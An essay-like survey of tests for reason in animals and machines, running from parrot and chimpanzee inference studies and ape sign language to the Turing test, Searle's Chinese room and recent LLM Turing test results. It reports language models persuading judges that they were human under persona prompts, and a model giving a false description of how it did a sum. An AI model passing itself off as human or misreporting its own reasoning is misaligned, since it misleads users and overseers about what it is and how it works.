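Irene Pepperberg and colleagues, including Mody and Carey, gave the four-cup task to a grey parrot named Griffin in 2019. He did better than five-year-old children, and controls ruled out the possibility that he had learned to pick the cup beside the empty one. Griffin is one bird with years of laboratory training, and apes had failed related tasks. But Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported in 2021 that olive baboons could also complete the whole inference in a food-choice test.

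None of this shows that a parrot thinks in sentences joined by "or" and "not". Griffin might have tracked how likely each cup was to hold a nut, and shifted A's probability to B when A turned out to be empty. But that is also an inference, so if reason includes the capacity to infer, Griffin has a little of it even on this explanation.

The change from two cups to four is an example of a stricter test correcting a weaker one. Mody and Carey identified how a subject might pass the two-cup test without reasoning, and they designed the four-cup test so that this method would fail. They also tested children, some of whom failed. A researcher who only wanted to rank animals below human beings would have had little reason to publish that result, and no reason to help test a parrot that outperformed five-year-olds.

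### When the evidence turns out to be a stone

A reasoner should also give up a conclusion when the evidence for it is discredited. In five experiments, Schleihauf, Sanford, Call and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees do this (*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, *Science*, 2025).

In the simpler experiments, a chimpanzee received a clue about which box held food, chose a box, received a conflicting clue and could then choose again. According to 404 Media's *Chimps are capable of human like rational thought breakthrough study finds*, a weak clue was the sound of a shaken box and a strong one was a direct view of the food. The chimpanzees changed their minds when the second clue was stronger and mostly kept to their first choice when it was weaker.

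Comparing the two orders of clues rules out two simple explanations. A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would have switched both times, and one that always stuck to its first choice would never have switched. But the sight of food might attract a chimpanzee more strongly than a rattling sound does, in which case the chimpanzee would favour the stronger clue without thinking about evidence.

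The last experiment bears on this possibility. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes chimpanzees hearing something rattle in one box, as an apple would. When the experimenter then took a stone out of that box, the chimpanzees immediately preferred the other one. The stone explained the noise, so the noise was no longer a reason to expect an apple. Hanna Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that changing one's mind when a reason is defeated is evidence of being aware of why one holds a belief. She contrasts this with merely responding to evidence, which many animals do without reflection.

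An experimenter still has to consider two simpler explanations. The stone might put a chimpanzee off the box just because stones are not food, whatever the chimpanzee thought about the noise. To rule this out, the experimenter has to show the same stone when it does not undermine the earlier clue, for example when the chimpanzee has also seen an apple go into the box. Alternatively, the chimpanzee might revise its estimate of where the food is without thinking about its own reasons. Success in the stone experiment would then show inference, but not the awareness that Schleihauf describes.

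Particle.news' *Study Finds Chimpanzees Revise Beliefs When Stronger Evidence Emerges* describes a study of twenty chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. They chose in line with the evidence in about 80% of trials, and roughly 18 of the 20 showed the pattern. These figures are second-hand and seem to combine different experiments, so they are only a rough guide. If they are about right, the result, unlike the parrot's, does not depend on one or two gifted animals.

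### Sending apes to school

La Mettrie's proposal to educate an ape got a fair test in the 1960s, when Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe as if she were a deaf child. Her teachers used American Sign Language around her and did not speak. Sankey describes their precautions. They counted a sign as reliable only if three observers had seen her use it on fifteen consecutive days, and by the age of five she had 132 reliable signs. To guard against the unintentional cues Pfungst had identified, one person showed Washoe an object and another, who could not see it, recorded her sign.

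Roger Fouts, who worked with Washoe for decades, later arranged for her adopted son Loulis to learn signs from her. People restricted their signing in front of him, and Washoe sometimes moulded his hands into the right shapes, so human cueing is an unlikely explanation of how he learned. This does not show that either chimpanzee did more than make signs that brought results, which is how Descartes had explained the magpie.

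To find out whether a chimpanzee could make sentences, Herbert Terrace and his team taught sign language to one named Nim Chimpsky between 1973 and 1977. Nim learned 125 signs and combined them more than 20,000 times in two years. Certain kinds of sign tended to come in certain positions, which at first looked like grammar.

Terrace changed his mind after analysing the records and videotapes, and he published the results in 1979. Nim's vocabulary had grown, but the average length of his utterances had stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs. His longest utterance was sixteen signs, but it used only five different ones, repeated in various orders to ask for an orange. Only about a tenth of his signing was spontaneous. Almost 40% of the signs he made in response to a teacher repeated some or all of what the teacher had just signed, and about half the time he began while the teacher was still signing.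 The grammar in his utterances could therefore have come from his teachers. Terrace also examined film of Washoe and concluded that she imitated as much as Nim did.

Nim had many teachers, who drilled him for rewards, which is not how children learn to talk. So Terrace's findings are better evidence about what Nim was doing than about what any chimpanzee could learn. But they give a precise lower explanation of Nim's apparent sentences, and Terrace reached it though he had hoped for a different result.

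Sue Savage-Rumbaugh had more encouraging results with Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to use a keyboard of abstract symbols by watching his adoptive mother's lessons. His mother mastered only six symbols in two years. On his first morning without her, Kanzi pressed the keys for "apple" and "chase", picked up an apple, looked at Savage-Rumbaugh and ran off. Tests showed that he understood about 150 spoken words while still young. Patricia Greenfield, who studied how children learn language, found simple rules in his combinations, which she and Savage-Rumbaugh called a "protogrammar".

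Sankey suggests that Washoe and Kanzi might pass Descartes's test, because both reportedly used signs in new situations and new combinations. But Descartes required a reply to the meaning of anything that was said, and neither ape could do anything like that. Even so, their use of signs is more flexible than that of a magpie taught to say "good-day", and it counts against Descartes's claim that animals have no reason at all.

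Researchers also study what apes communicate to each other. In *Extensive compositionality in wild bonobos* (2025), Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend analysed about 700 recordings of bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They estimated what each call meant from notes on more than 300 features of the circumstances, then compared the meanings of the calls with those of their combinations. A combination can simply add two meanings, as in "blond dancer", or one part can modify the other, as in "bad dancer", which describes someone who dances badly but need not be a bad person. The researchers found four combinations whose meaning depended on their parts, and in three of them one call seemed to modify the other.

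Porphyry complained that people judge animals' sounds without knowing what they mean, and this study begins to address this complaint. The bonobos were wild and untrained, so neither imitation of human trainers nor human rewards can explain the results. The study's weakness is that the researchers estimated the calls' meanings from the circumstances in which they were made. A stronger test would be to play recorded combinations to bonobos and see whether they respond as the estimated meanings predict. Combining a few pairs of calls is also much simpler than holding a conversation.

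### From words to syntax to recursion

The standard for animal language rose during this research. Critics asked whether Washoe used grammar after the Gardners reported her vocabulary, and when researchers reported some order in apes' signing, others looked for a more demanding criterion. In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion might be the only part of the language faculty that is unique to humans and to language. Recursion lets a speaker put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind, as in "the mouse that the cat that I fed chased".

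The demand for syntax corrected a real weakness, because a chimpanzee can learn that a gesture brings an orange without understanding the gesture as a word. Nim's records show that even long strings of signs may consist only of such gestures. Descartes had already required that a speaker *arrange* words, and linguists had long regarded grammar as essential to language, so the demand was not invented to exclude Washoe. But Washoe could have thought about the objects she named without being able to make a sentence about them.

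Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch asked what is peculiar to human language, and recursion is a reasonable thing to study for that purpose. It is a poor criterion for reason, because nobody has shown that a creature needs recursive grammar to work out which cup has the nut. They proposed recursion because humans seemed to have it and other animals to lack it, so citing an animal's lack of it as proof that only humans reason would also be circular by calibration.

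Researchers have since trained starlings and crows to recognise or produce patterns with one pair of items nested inside another. Critics replied that the birds could do this by counting or by learned associations. New tests could separate these explanations, as the four-cup task did, but the same standard should apply to people. Most people cannot understand a spoken sentence with three clauses nested in its middle unless they write it down, yet nobody concludes that they have no grammar.

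### Whether the canon is biased

The canon's critics say that it makes false denials more likely. Some object to justifying it by simplicity, as many later psychologists did, although Morgan had not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that different kinds of simplicity can conflict. Explaining chimpanzee behaviour by association alone involves fewer mental processes than adding human-like causal learning. But because humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, supposing that they inherited the same ability may require fewer evolutionary changes. Elliott Sober used this kind of conflict to argue that the canon is not a reliable general guide. Simon Fitzpatrick went further and proposed that researchers abandon it and follow the evidence for each explanation.

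Another complaint concerns statistics. Researchers usually start from a null hypothesis, such as "this animal lacks the ability", and reject it only if the results would be improbable if it were true. They take more care to avoid a false positive (crediting the animal with an ability it lacks) than a false negative (missing one it has). *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis* (Andrews and Huss, 2014) argues that this practice does not justify being more afraid of anthropomorphism than of the opposite mistake, which it calls anthropectomy. Any bias comes from how people formulate the null hypothesis or weigh the errors, not from the statistical method itself. *Not null enough* (Bausman and Halina, 2018) similarly rejects the habit of calling the simpler explanation a "null" and accepting it until someone disproves it.

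These criticisms apply most strongly when a researcher uses the canon to choose association over reasoning even though both predict a result equally well. This treats a lack of evidence for reasoning as evidence that the animal does not reason. The researcher should instead say that she does not know which explanation is right, unless other evidence favours one. *Morgan's canon is not evidence* raises a related doubt about using the canon as a foundation for theories of what only humans can do.

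The canon is best defended as a more modest rule. Associative learning occurs in nearly all vertebrates, and in honeybees and cuttlefish, so when researchers know their animals can learn this way, it is sensible to check whether this explains the behaviour before crediting them with anything more. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, argues that people have often misread Morgan as condemning all mental explanations, when he wanted the least mentalistic interpretation that was still *fair*. Clever Hans shows why some such caution is necessary, since he convinced many intelligent people who watched him. But the canon could only give people a reason to look for another explanation, and Pfungst's experiments were needed to show which one was right.

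### The idealised human

Caution about animals does not help if researchers overestimate people. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), Buckner calls this mistake "anthropofabulation". Researchers who make it define a mental ability by how humans perform, and they also exaggerate how well humans perform. An animal then fails for not doing something that people seldom do either.

His main example is theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states, such as seeing or wanting, to others. Chimpanzees competing for food respond well to what a rival can see, but they mostly do badly in cooperative tasks. Some researchers count success in the competitive tasks as a form of theory of mind. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues do not, because they require an animal to represent mental states and reason about them across many situations. Yet Povinelli accepts that people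 do not rely on this ability most of the time in everyday dealings with each other. Much human social behaviour might therefore fail his standard.

Povinelli could reply that he is describing what people can do at their best, and that this is a real difference from chimpanzees even if it rarely shows. Buckner accepts that such abilities are worth studying, but he objects to treating them as the only *genuine* form of theory of mind, because that settles by definition a question the experiments were meant to answer. Researchers could instead say that chimpanzees have some of the ability and that people sometimes have more.

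The comparisons are often unfair too. Buckner cites a review by Christophe Boesch, who found that experimenters had repeatedly compared captive chimpanzees with free-living humans. The children dealt with members of their own species and often had a parent nearby, while the chimpanzees dealt with humans and had no parent nearby. Any of these differences might explain a difference in scores.

Buckner's remedy is Hume's principle that an explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals should apply to both. He interprets it as a demand for equal scepticism. A researcher who will not credit a chimpanzee with reasoning until she has ruled out association should not credit a person with it merely because he says he reasoned. People often give reasons for choices they made on a whim, and they sometimes sincerely remember things that never happened. Even under this principle, people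 may usually pass a fair test that chimpanzees usually fail.

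## Machines that can hold a conversation

Buckner wanted researchers to judge people and animals by the same standard. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) had already used this kind of comparison in a test for machines. A judge questions a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and each tries to convince the judge that it is human. Turing was answering an opponent who had cited Descartes.

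The opponent was Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at the University of Manchester. Turing worked there too, and engineers at the university had recently built one of the first computers to store its own program. In a London lecture in June 1949, Jefferson recalled Descartes's point that a parrot repeats only what people have taught it and never uses words to express thoughts of its own. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols".

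Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, reports that Turing read a copy of Jefferson's lecture and marked the passage about Descartes in pencil. Until then Turing had preferred to test machines with chess, but at a Manchester seminar that October, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because someone could write down all its rules. Nobody can write down the rules for conversing well, and Gonçalves infers that Turing chose conversation as a concession to both Jefferson and Polanyi. The evidence is circumstantial, but it fits Turing's paper, in which he quotes Jefferson at length and answers him by name.

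### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to decide which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. Later in the paper, the machine plays alongside a man who takes the woman's part. In the version that became standard, a machine and a human each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

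Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this was only a forecast, and that the criterion was the comparison with the human players. People often treat the 70% figure as the pass mark instead.

Turing claimed less for the imitation game than many of his readers have. He did not define thinking as success in it, and he conceded that a machine might lose while doing something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what people do. He therefore avoided Descartes's weakest inference, that a creature lacks reason because it does not talk.

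Turing argued for taking a pass seriously on grounds of consistency. We can't observe other people's thoughts and we judge from what they say and do, so we need some reason for refusing the same evidence from a machine. He compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his imagined example, an examiner asks a machine why its sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine replies that the change would spoil the metre. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up as merely parroting.

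The game also protects the machine from some of the judge's prejudices. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. A judge who wants human beings to win can't favor them if he doesn't know which player is human. But the game doesn't correct his ideas about what human beings sound like, and these ideas mattered a great deal in later experiments.

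Gonçalves argues that Turing meant the imitation game as a thought experiment. Turing kept changing the players, never said how many interrogators to use and put the experiment off until the end of the century. His friend Robin Gandy, who remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud with a giggle, called the paper propaganda. But Turing also wrote that only doing the experiment could satisfactorily support his predictions, so later researchers had some reason to try it.

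### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1956 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Claude Shannon observed that a machine might win the game by looking up its answers in "a suitable dictionary". The philosopher Ned Block developed the idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his example, programmers write out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. The machine could pass as human for an hour, though Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a toaster. The intelligence in its replies would be the programmers', much as Aquinas attributed the order in a clock's movements to its maker.

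The machine has to store an enormous number of conversations. If the judge can make 10¹⁵ sensible eight-word remarks, as in the arithmetic about Descartes, the machine needs only one reply to each. But its second reply has to suit both of the judge's remarks, so it needs 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁰ stored conversations to answer two. It needs 10⁶⁰ to answer four and 10⁹⁰ to answer six, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

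These assumptions favor the machine, since real judges know more than a thousand words. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) cites a calculation by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber that even a machine with a memory as large as the information capacity of the entire known universe could keep up a conversation for less than a minute.

This is the best reply to Block, and he can accept it. He needs the machine only to be conceivable, because if something could pass without being intelligent, then intelligence cannot be defined as the ability to pass. He is right about that, but a criterion has to be reliable only for the things we are likely to meet, and we will never meet a machine that holds an hour's conversation by looking up its replies. Descartes said much the same about talking machines, which he considered morally impossible but not contradictory.

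The arithmetic also shows that today's chatbots are not Block's machine. They run on large language models, which companies train on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. One such model, LLaMa-3.1-405B, has about 405 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the 10¹⁵ replies it would have to store to answer a judge's first remark. It must therefore compose most of its replies by some more general method, as Pascal's wheels did with sums, but this does not show that the method is reasoning.

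### The man in the Chinese room

John Searle's objection, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), applies to any program. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. He identifies the characters by their shapes, looks up what to do in the rulebook and passes other characters out. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a native speaker, yet Searle doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program would do nothing more than he does. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

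The best reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room, and would still not understand Chinese. But his head would then contain two largely separate sets of abilities. He would answer an English question about his mother from his own memories, but he would answer the same question in Chinese by following the rules, without knowing what his answer meant. His sincere statement in English that he understands no Chinese would therefore be poor evidence about whether the rules had produced understanding. This reply does not prove that the system understands Chinese, but it leaves Searle without proof that it doesn't.

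Searle's argument is also weaker against inference than against understanding. Suppose someone passes in a new puzzle about which of three boxes contains a nut, and the right answer comes out. Something in the room has excluded two boxes, even if nothing in it knows what a nut is. Searle would say that the shuffled characters amount to an inference only for an outsider who can read them. If so, he has to explain why the same isn't true of signals between nerve cells. He thought brains have causal powers that programs lack, but he couldn't say what those powers are.

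Descartes held that no machine could pass the language test and that anything that did pass it had a mind. Block and Searle suppose that a machine does pass and deny that it has a mind. In the earlier notation, Descartes put P(E|not R), the chance that a thing without reason could converse, close to zero, and they argue that it might be much higher. Anyone who puts it as high as P(E|R) is in the scholastics' position and can no longer treat a machine's failure to converse as evidence that it lacks reason. Searle is consistent about this because he relies on what machines are made of, not on what they fail to say.

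### Playing the game with language models

For decades the objections were hypothetical. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that in three-party tests of older language models, judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. In Jones and Bergen's own experiments, which they first made public in 2025, large language models passed the test.

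Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and as human witness. The judge chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes and then decided which was human. Some models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a "persona" prompt telling them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention. They later ran 15-minute games with 205 more online workers.

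| Machine | Judges chose it as the human, 5 minutes | Judges chose it as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

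A judge who guessed would pick the machine as the human half the time, so the three models with a persona passed by Turing's comparison. The students did a little better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games.

The 73% is too high for the machine to count as indistinguishable from a person, because a judge who always voted against his first impression would have identified GPT-4.5 nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people talk, and that a machine can match this idea better than a real person does. They also acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old and the human witnesses were not.

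Judges were free to choose their questions, but they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Turing had expected interrogators to ask for sums and chess moves. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though the judges who did this may have been more skilful. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that it didn't know something. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness".

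The result also appeared in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in that language in May 2026. They predicted beforehand that the machine would fail, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions, which reduced their influence on its performance. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. With so few verdicts, the study can't rule out that Finns would be right in somewhat more than 60% of games. It is more informative about cues. Judges who relied on the language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong much more often than right.

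In a harder version, a machine has to imitate a particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues gave a model ten years of one author's private messages and had 20 of his friends and colleagues act as judges. The judges preferred the machine to a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, but preferred the author to the machine in 13 of 20. Guessing could easily have produced both results.

### Has anyone moved the criterion?

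Some writers think that machines have now done what the sceptics said was impossible. Descartes wrote that nobody could conceive of a machine that answered the meaning of whatever was said to it, and Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, observe that language models appear to do this. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues answer yes. They argue that we should infer general intelligence from machines' behaviour, as we do with other people, and that many objections demand a perfection or breadth that no human has. On this view, a critic who treated Turing's game as a serious test until 2025 and then found it trivial has shifted the criterion.

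Chess is a well-known precedent. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everybody at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer talking about poetry to playing. In 1996 the computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

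Hofstadter changed his mind after the event, but he had a reason that anyone could check. Deep Blue examined about a hundred million positions a second, and its designers could explain how searching on that scale produced good moves. He had learned of another way to play chess well, just as Pfungst's audience learned of another way for a horse to give the right answer. A critic who says only "a machine has done it, so it can't have needed thought" hasn't learned of another way to do the task, and is using a criterion that no machine could ever meet.

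Critics on the other side say the imitation game was never a good criterion. Block and Searle both published their objections when no machine came close to passing, so nobody can fairly accuse them of changing the criterion because machines could meet it. Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagined islanders who have seen no flying animal except seagulls. They decide that a thing flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test. French thought Turing's game likewise detects only thoroughly human intelligence.

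Human beings can fail such a test too. Segersven and Henttonen mention earlier research in which even the children of Somali immigrants, who had grown up in Finland, found it difficult to pass as majority Finns. They obviously had reason and spoke the language, but they lacked some of the knowledge that members of a particular group take for granted.

Jones and Bergen's figures also support the critics. The same GPT-4.5 convinced judges that it was human in 36% of games with one prompt and 73% with another that told it to use slang. The change of prompt can hardly have doubled its ability to draw inferences. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, though it could write computer programs and ELIZA could do little more than turn a person's statements into questions. A low score in the imitation game is therefore very weak evidence that a machine lacks reason, and much of the difference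 between two scores may be due to the manner in which the machines converse.

In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) had argued that models like ChatGPT were unlikely to pass the test because companies build them to be correct, while Turing's machine would have to make the mistakes that average people make. He allowed that someone could train a model to make suitable mistakes, and a persona prompt evidently achieves part of the same effect. The models without a persona prompt behaved roughly as he expected.

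The need for a persona makes it harder to claim that Turing's own conditions have been met. Turing wanted his machine to acquire human fallibility as it learned, without special coaching, and in 1951 he called it a gross form of cheating to steer a machine's experience towards an intended result. Gonçalves argues in *Passed the Turing Test* that language models have realised Turing's idea, because they learn from experience and don't rely on prepared tricks. But in his other paper he says that a machine specially prepared for the game isn't a valid player, and that nobody has ever seen a practical Turing test.

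Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without them would simply admit to being a model. That is reasonable, but the more useful point is that the prompt contained very little. Jones and Bergen could use it to make GPT-4.5 sound bored or leave out capital letters, but they couldn't write an apt reply in advance to every message a stranger might send. The coaching helps to explain why judges took the machine for a person, but not why its replies fitted what the judges had said.

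Descartes's language test is the better criterion because it requires fitting replies, which a machine can give while openly admitting that it is a machine. Someone who wants to know whether a model can reason should set it unfamiliar problems, change them slightly and ask it to find faults in its own answers, regardless of whether it sounds like a student. Turing expected that a merely elaborate machine could be detected because it would keep making the same sort of mistake and be unable to correct it in argument.

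In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) think that apt replies can still mislead us. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that there is a mind behind fluent language when the evidence for one is insufficient. The name comes from pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds. Until recently, everything that talked fluently had a human mind, so people had no practice in separating fluency from having a mind. Language models also learn from text written by people who were reasoning, and might reproduce the look of an argument without following one.

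The comparison with clouds is limited, because a cloud does not answer questions. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom Freire and colleagues discuss, argue that the impression of talking to a real speaker soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long exchanges, and that a more consistent performance may only strengthen a false impression. That could be true of feelings, which a machine might describe without having any, but it is much less plausible for inference. If a machine reliably solves new problems that nobody could solve without inferring, calling its success an illusion does not explain how it got the answers.

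### Human standards for machines

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2025), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn that judging machines by human standards can lead people to overlook what the machines can do, and they describe two ways this happens. They agree that people also sometimes see human minds where there are none.

They call one of these auxiliary oversight, which is concluding that a machine lacks an ability when it failed the test because of something else the test demands. An experimenter might make this mistake by asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical. The model may answer questions about grammar badly even though it reliably assigns higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. Porphyry's Greeks would have made the same kind of mistake if they had tested a Scythian's reason in Greek.

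Unequal test conditions can skew comparisons between people and language models. Researchers had reported that people handled the most difficult sentences with nested clauses better than models did. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the people had received instructions and training with feedback, while the models had received neither. When he gave the models a few examples first, they outperformed the people. Boesch had complained of similarly unequal conditions in experiments on chimpanzees.

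Millière and Rathkopf call the other mistake mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a machine's success because it used a different method from ours. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

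The method isn't a stored table of answers, and if it gives the right total for new pairs of numbers, a critic who denies that it is really adding can object only that people add differently. The model's false description of its method is more troubling, since it suggests that the model's account of its reasons is a poor guide to how it reached an answer. However, people also give sincere but mistaken explanations of their choices, and nobody concludes from this that they never reason.

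A difference in method can still matter. If a model solves a puzzle only because it has seen that puzzle before, it will probably fail when someone changes the names and numbers. The critic can check this, and a failure would be evidence against the model. Millière and Rathkopf recommend studying a model's internal workings alongside its behaviour, and revising the tests as researchers learn more about those workings. Their proposal doesn't favour the machine, because such studies can reveal a shortcut as easily as an unfamiliar but sound method.

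### When the developer shapes the measure

Descartes also had an action test, which was whether a thing could cope with situations its makers had not prepared it for. One of its nearest modern equivalents is ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, but the best models at first scored less than 1%.

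A model's score on games like these can depend on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. Suppose a model solves six games in ten on a standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It solves nearly all of them on another harness, which uses the developer's own features for managing what the model can still see of earlier play. The developer would prefer to advertise the second score.

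The developer could fairly argue that its memory software should count as part of the machine, since remembering what happened ten moves ago is part of playing a game, and nobody would test a person's intelligence by taking away his memory. But a developer that sells access to its model gains from a high score, and here it would also have designed the features that produced one. A sceptic would ask whether those features help with games in general or only with the ones in the test. An examiner could find out by writing new games after the developer had finalised its software, and by trying similar features with competitors' models. Publishing scores with and without the memory software would at least show readers how much the result depends on whether they count it as part of the machine.

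A developer's income can depend directly on a definition, as it did in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement gave Microsoft rights only to technology that fell short of this definition. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had met it. OpenAI stood to gain at Microsoft's expense if the board decided that it had, because Microsoft would have no claim to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

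In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed that OpenAI would have achieved general intelligence once it had systems that could generate about 100 billion dollars in profit for its earliest investors. This measure suits two parties who don't trust each other's judgement, because accountants can estimate profits and there is no agreed way to measure general intelligence. But it doesn't work as a criterion of intelligence, because a brilliant machine would fail if its owner gave it away, and a dull one might pass if it had no competitors.

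The companies revised the contract in October 2025 to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached general intelligence. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after general intelligence. But OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed the declaration. A panel without a stake is a better judge than either company, though it would still have had to work out what "most economically valuable work" meant.

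In April 2026 the companies announced a further change, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress OpenAI's technology made. OpenAI can therefore no longer end the payments early by declaring that it has built a general intelligence.

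## The historical record of judges who stood to gain

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI made money depend on a definition. Philosophers writing about animals have rarely stated the stakes so explicitly, but a few said what people would lose if animals had reason.

### The Stoic dilemma

The fullest statement is in Plutarch's *De sollertia animalium* ("On the Cleverness of Animals"). Autobulus has just argued that dogs must have reason because they can go mad, and nothing can suffer a disorder of a faculty it lacks. His friend Soclarus admits that the inference seems justified, but he answers it with an argument from the Stoics and the Peripatetics, the followers of Aristotle. If all animals share in reason, either we are unjust when we fail to spare them, or we spare them and life becomes "impracticable or impossible". Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

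1. If animals have reason, we owe them justice.
2. If we owe them justice, we must stop killing and using them.
3. If we stop, we can no longer live, or can live only as beasts do.
4. Justice and a human life must both be possible.
5. So animals do not have reason.

The conclusion is about the minds of animals, but steps 1 to 4 concern only what people owe and need. A man who can't repay a loan could argue in the same way that his neighbour never lent him the money. If sparing animals were impossible, it would make more sense to conclude that justice does not require it. That would mean giving up step 1 or step 2, and it would give no evidence about whether dogs reason.

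Soclarus brings up the dilemma in reply to evidence about dogs, but it does not weaken that evidence. The Stoics had a developed theory of reason, so they probably had other grounds for denying reason to animals and used the dilemma only to show how much depended on the answer.

Autobulus complains that the Stoics base their account of justice on a claim about animals that they have not proved and that people do not generally accept. He adds that they are much stricter with Epicurus, who supposed that atoms swerve very slightly, partly to leave room for free will. They refuse to grant him even this without proof.

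Autobulus also rejects step 3. He credits Pythagoras with a way of using animals without injustice, which is to kill the harmful ones, tame the gentle ones, and keep those for work, milk and wool. He says life does not end when people have no more platters of fish or foie gras. Soclarus had made step 3 look stronger than it is by treating the loss of "refinement of living" as the loss of life itself. His better example was the nomads, who he said know no food but meat, and Autobulus never answers it. Soclarus then asks Autobulus to stop, because the arriving guests are hunters and there is no need to hurt their feelings.

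Porphyry copied the dilemma into his own book and attacked it at step 1. Sirkel explains that Porphyry thought justice consists in doing no harm to anything that does no harm, so a ploughing ox deserves justice whether or not it can reason. He said the Stoics had confused justice with love of humanity. He agreed with Autobulus that people eat meat for pleasure, not need. He was willing to extend justice to plants as far as possible, by taking fruit that has fallen and grain that has already died.

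Most of Porphyry's opponents thought that meat-eaters were excused if animals could not reason. Porphyry suspected that their appetite for meat came before their opinion of animals. He asks how a man could fail to "defame and calumniate animals" when he has already decided to cut them in pieces as if they were stones. If Porphyry was right about justice, meat-eaters gain nothing by denying that animals reason, because the denial would not excuse them.

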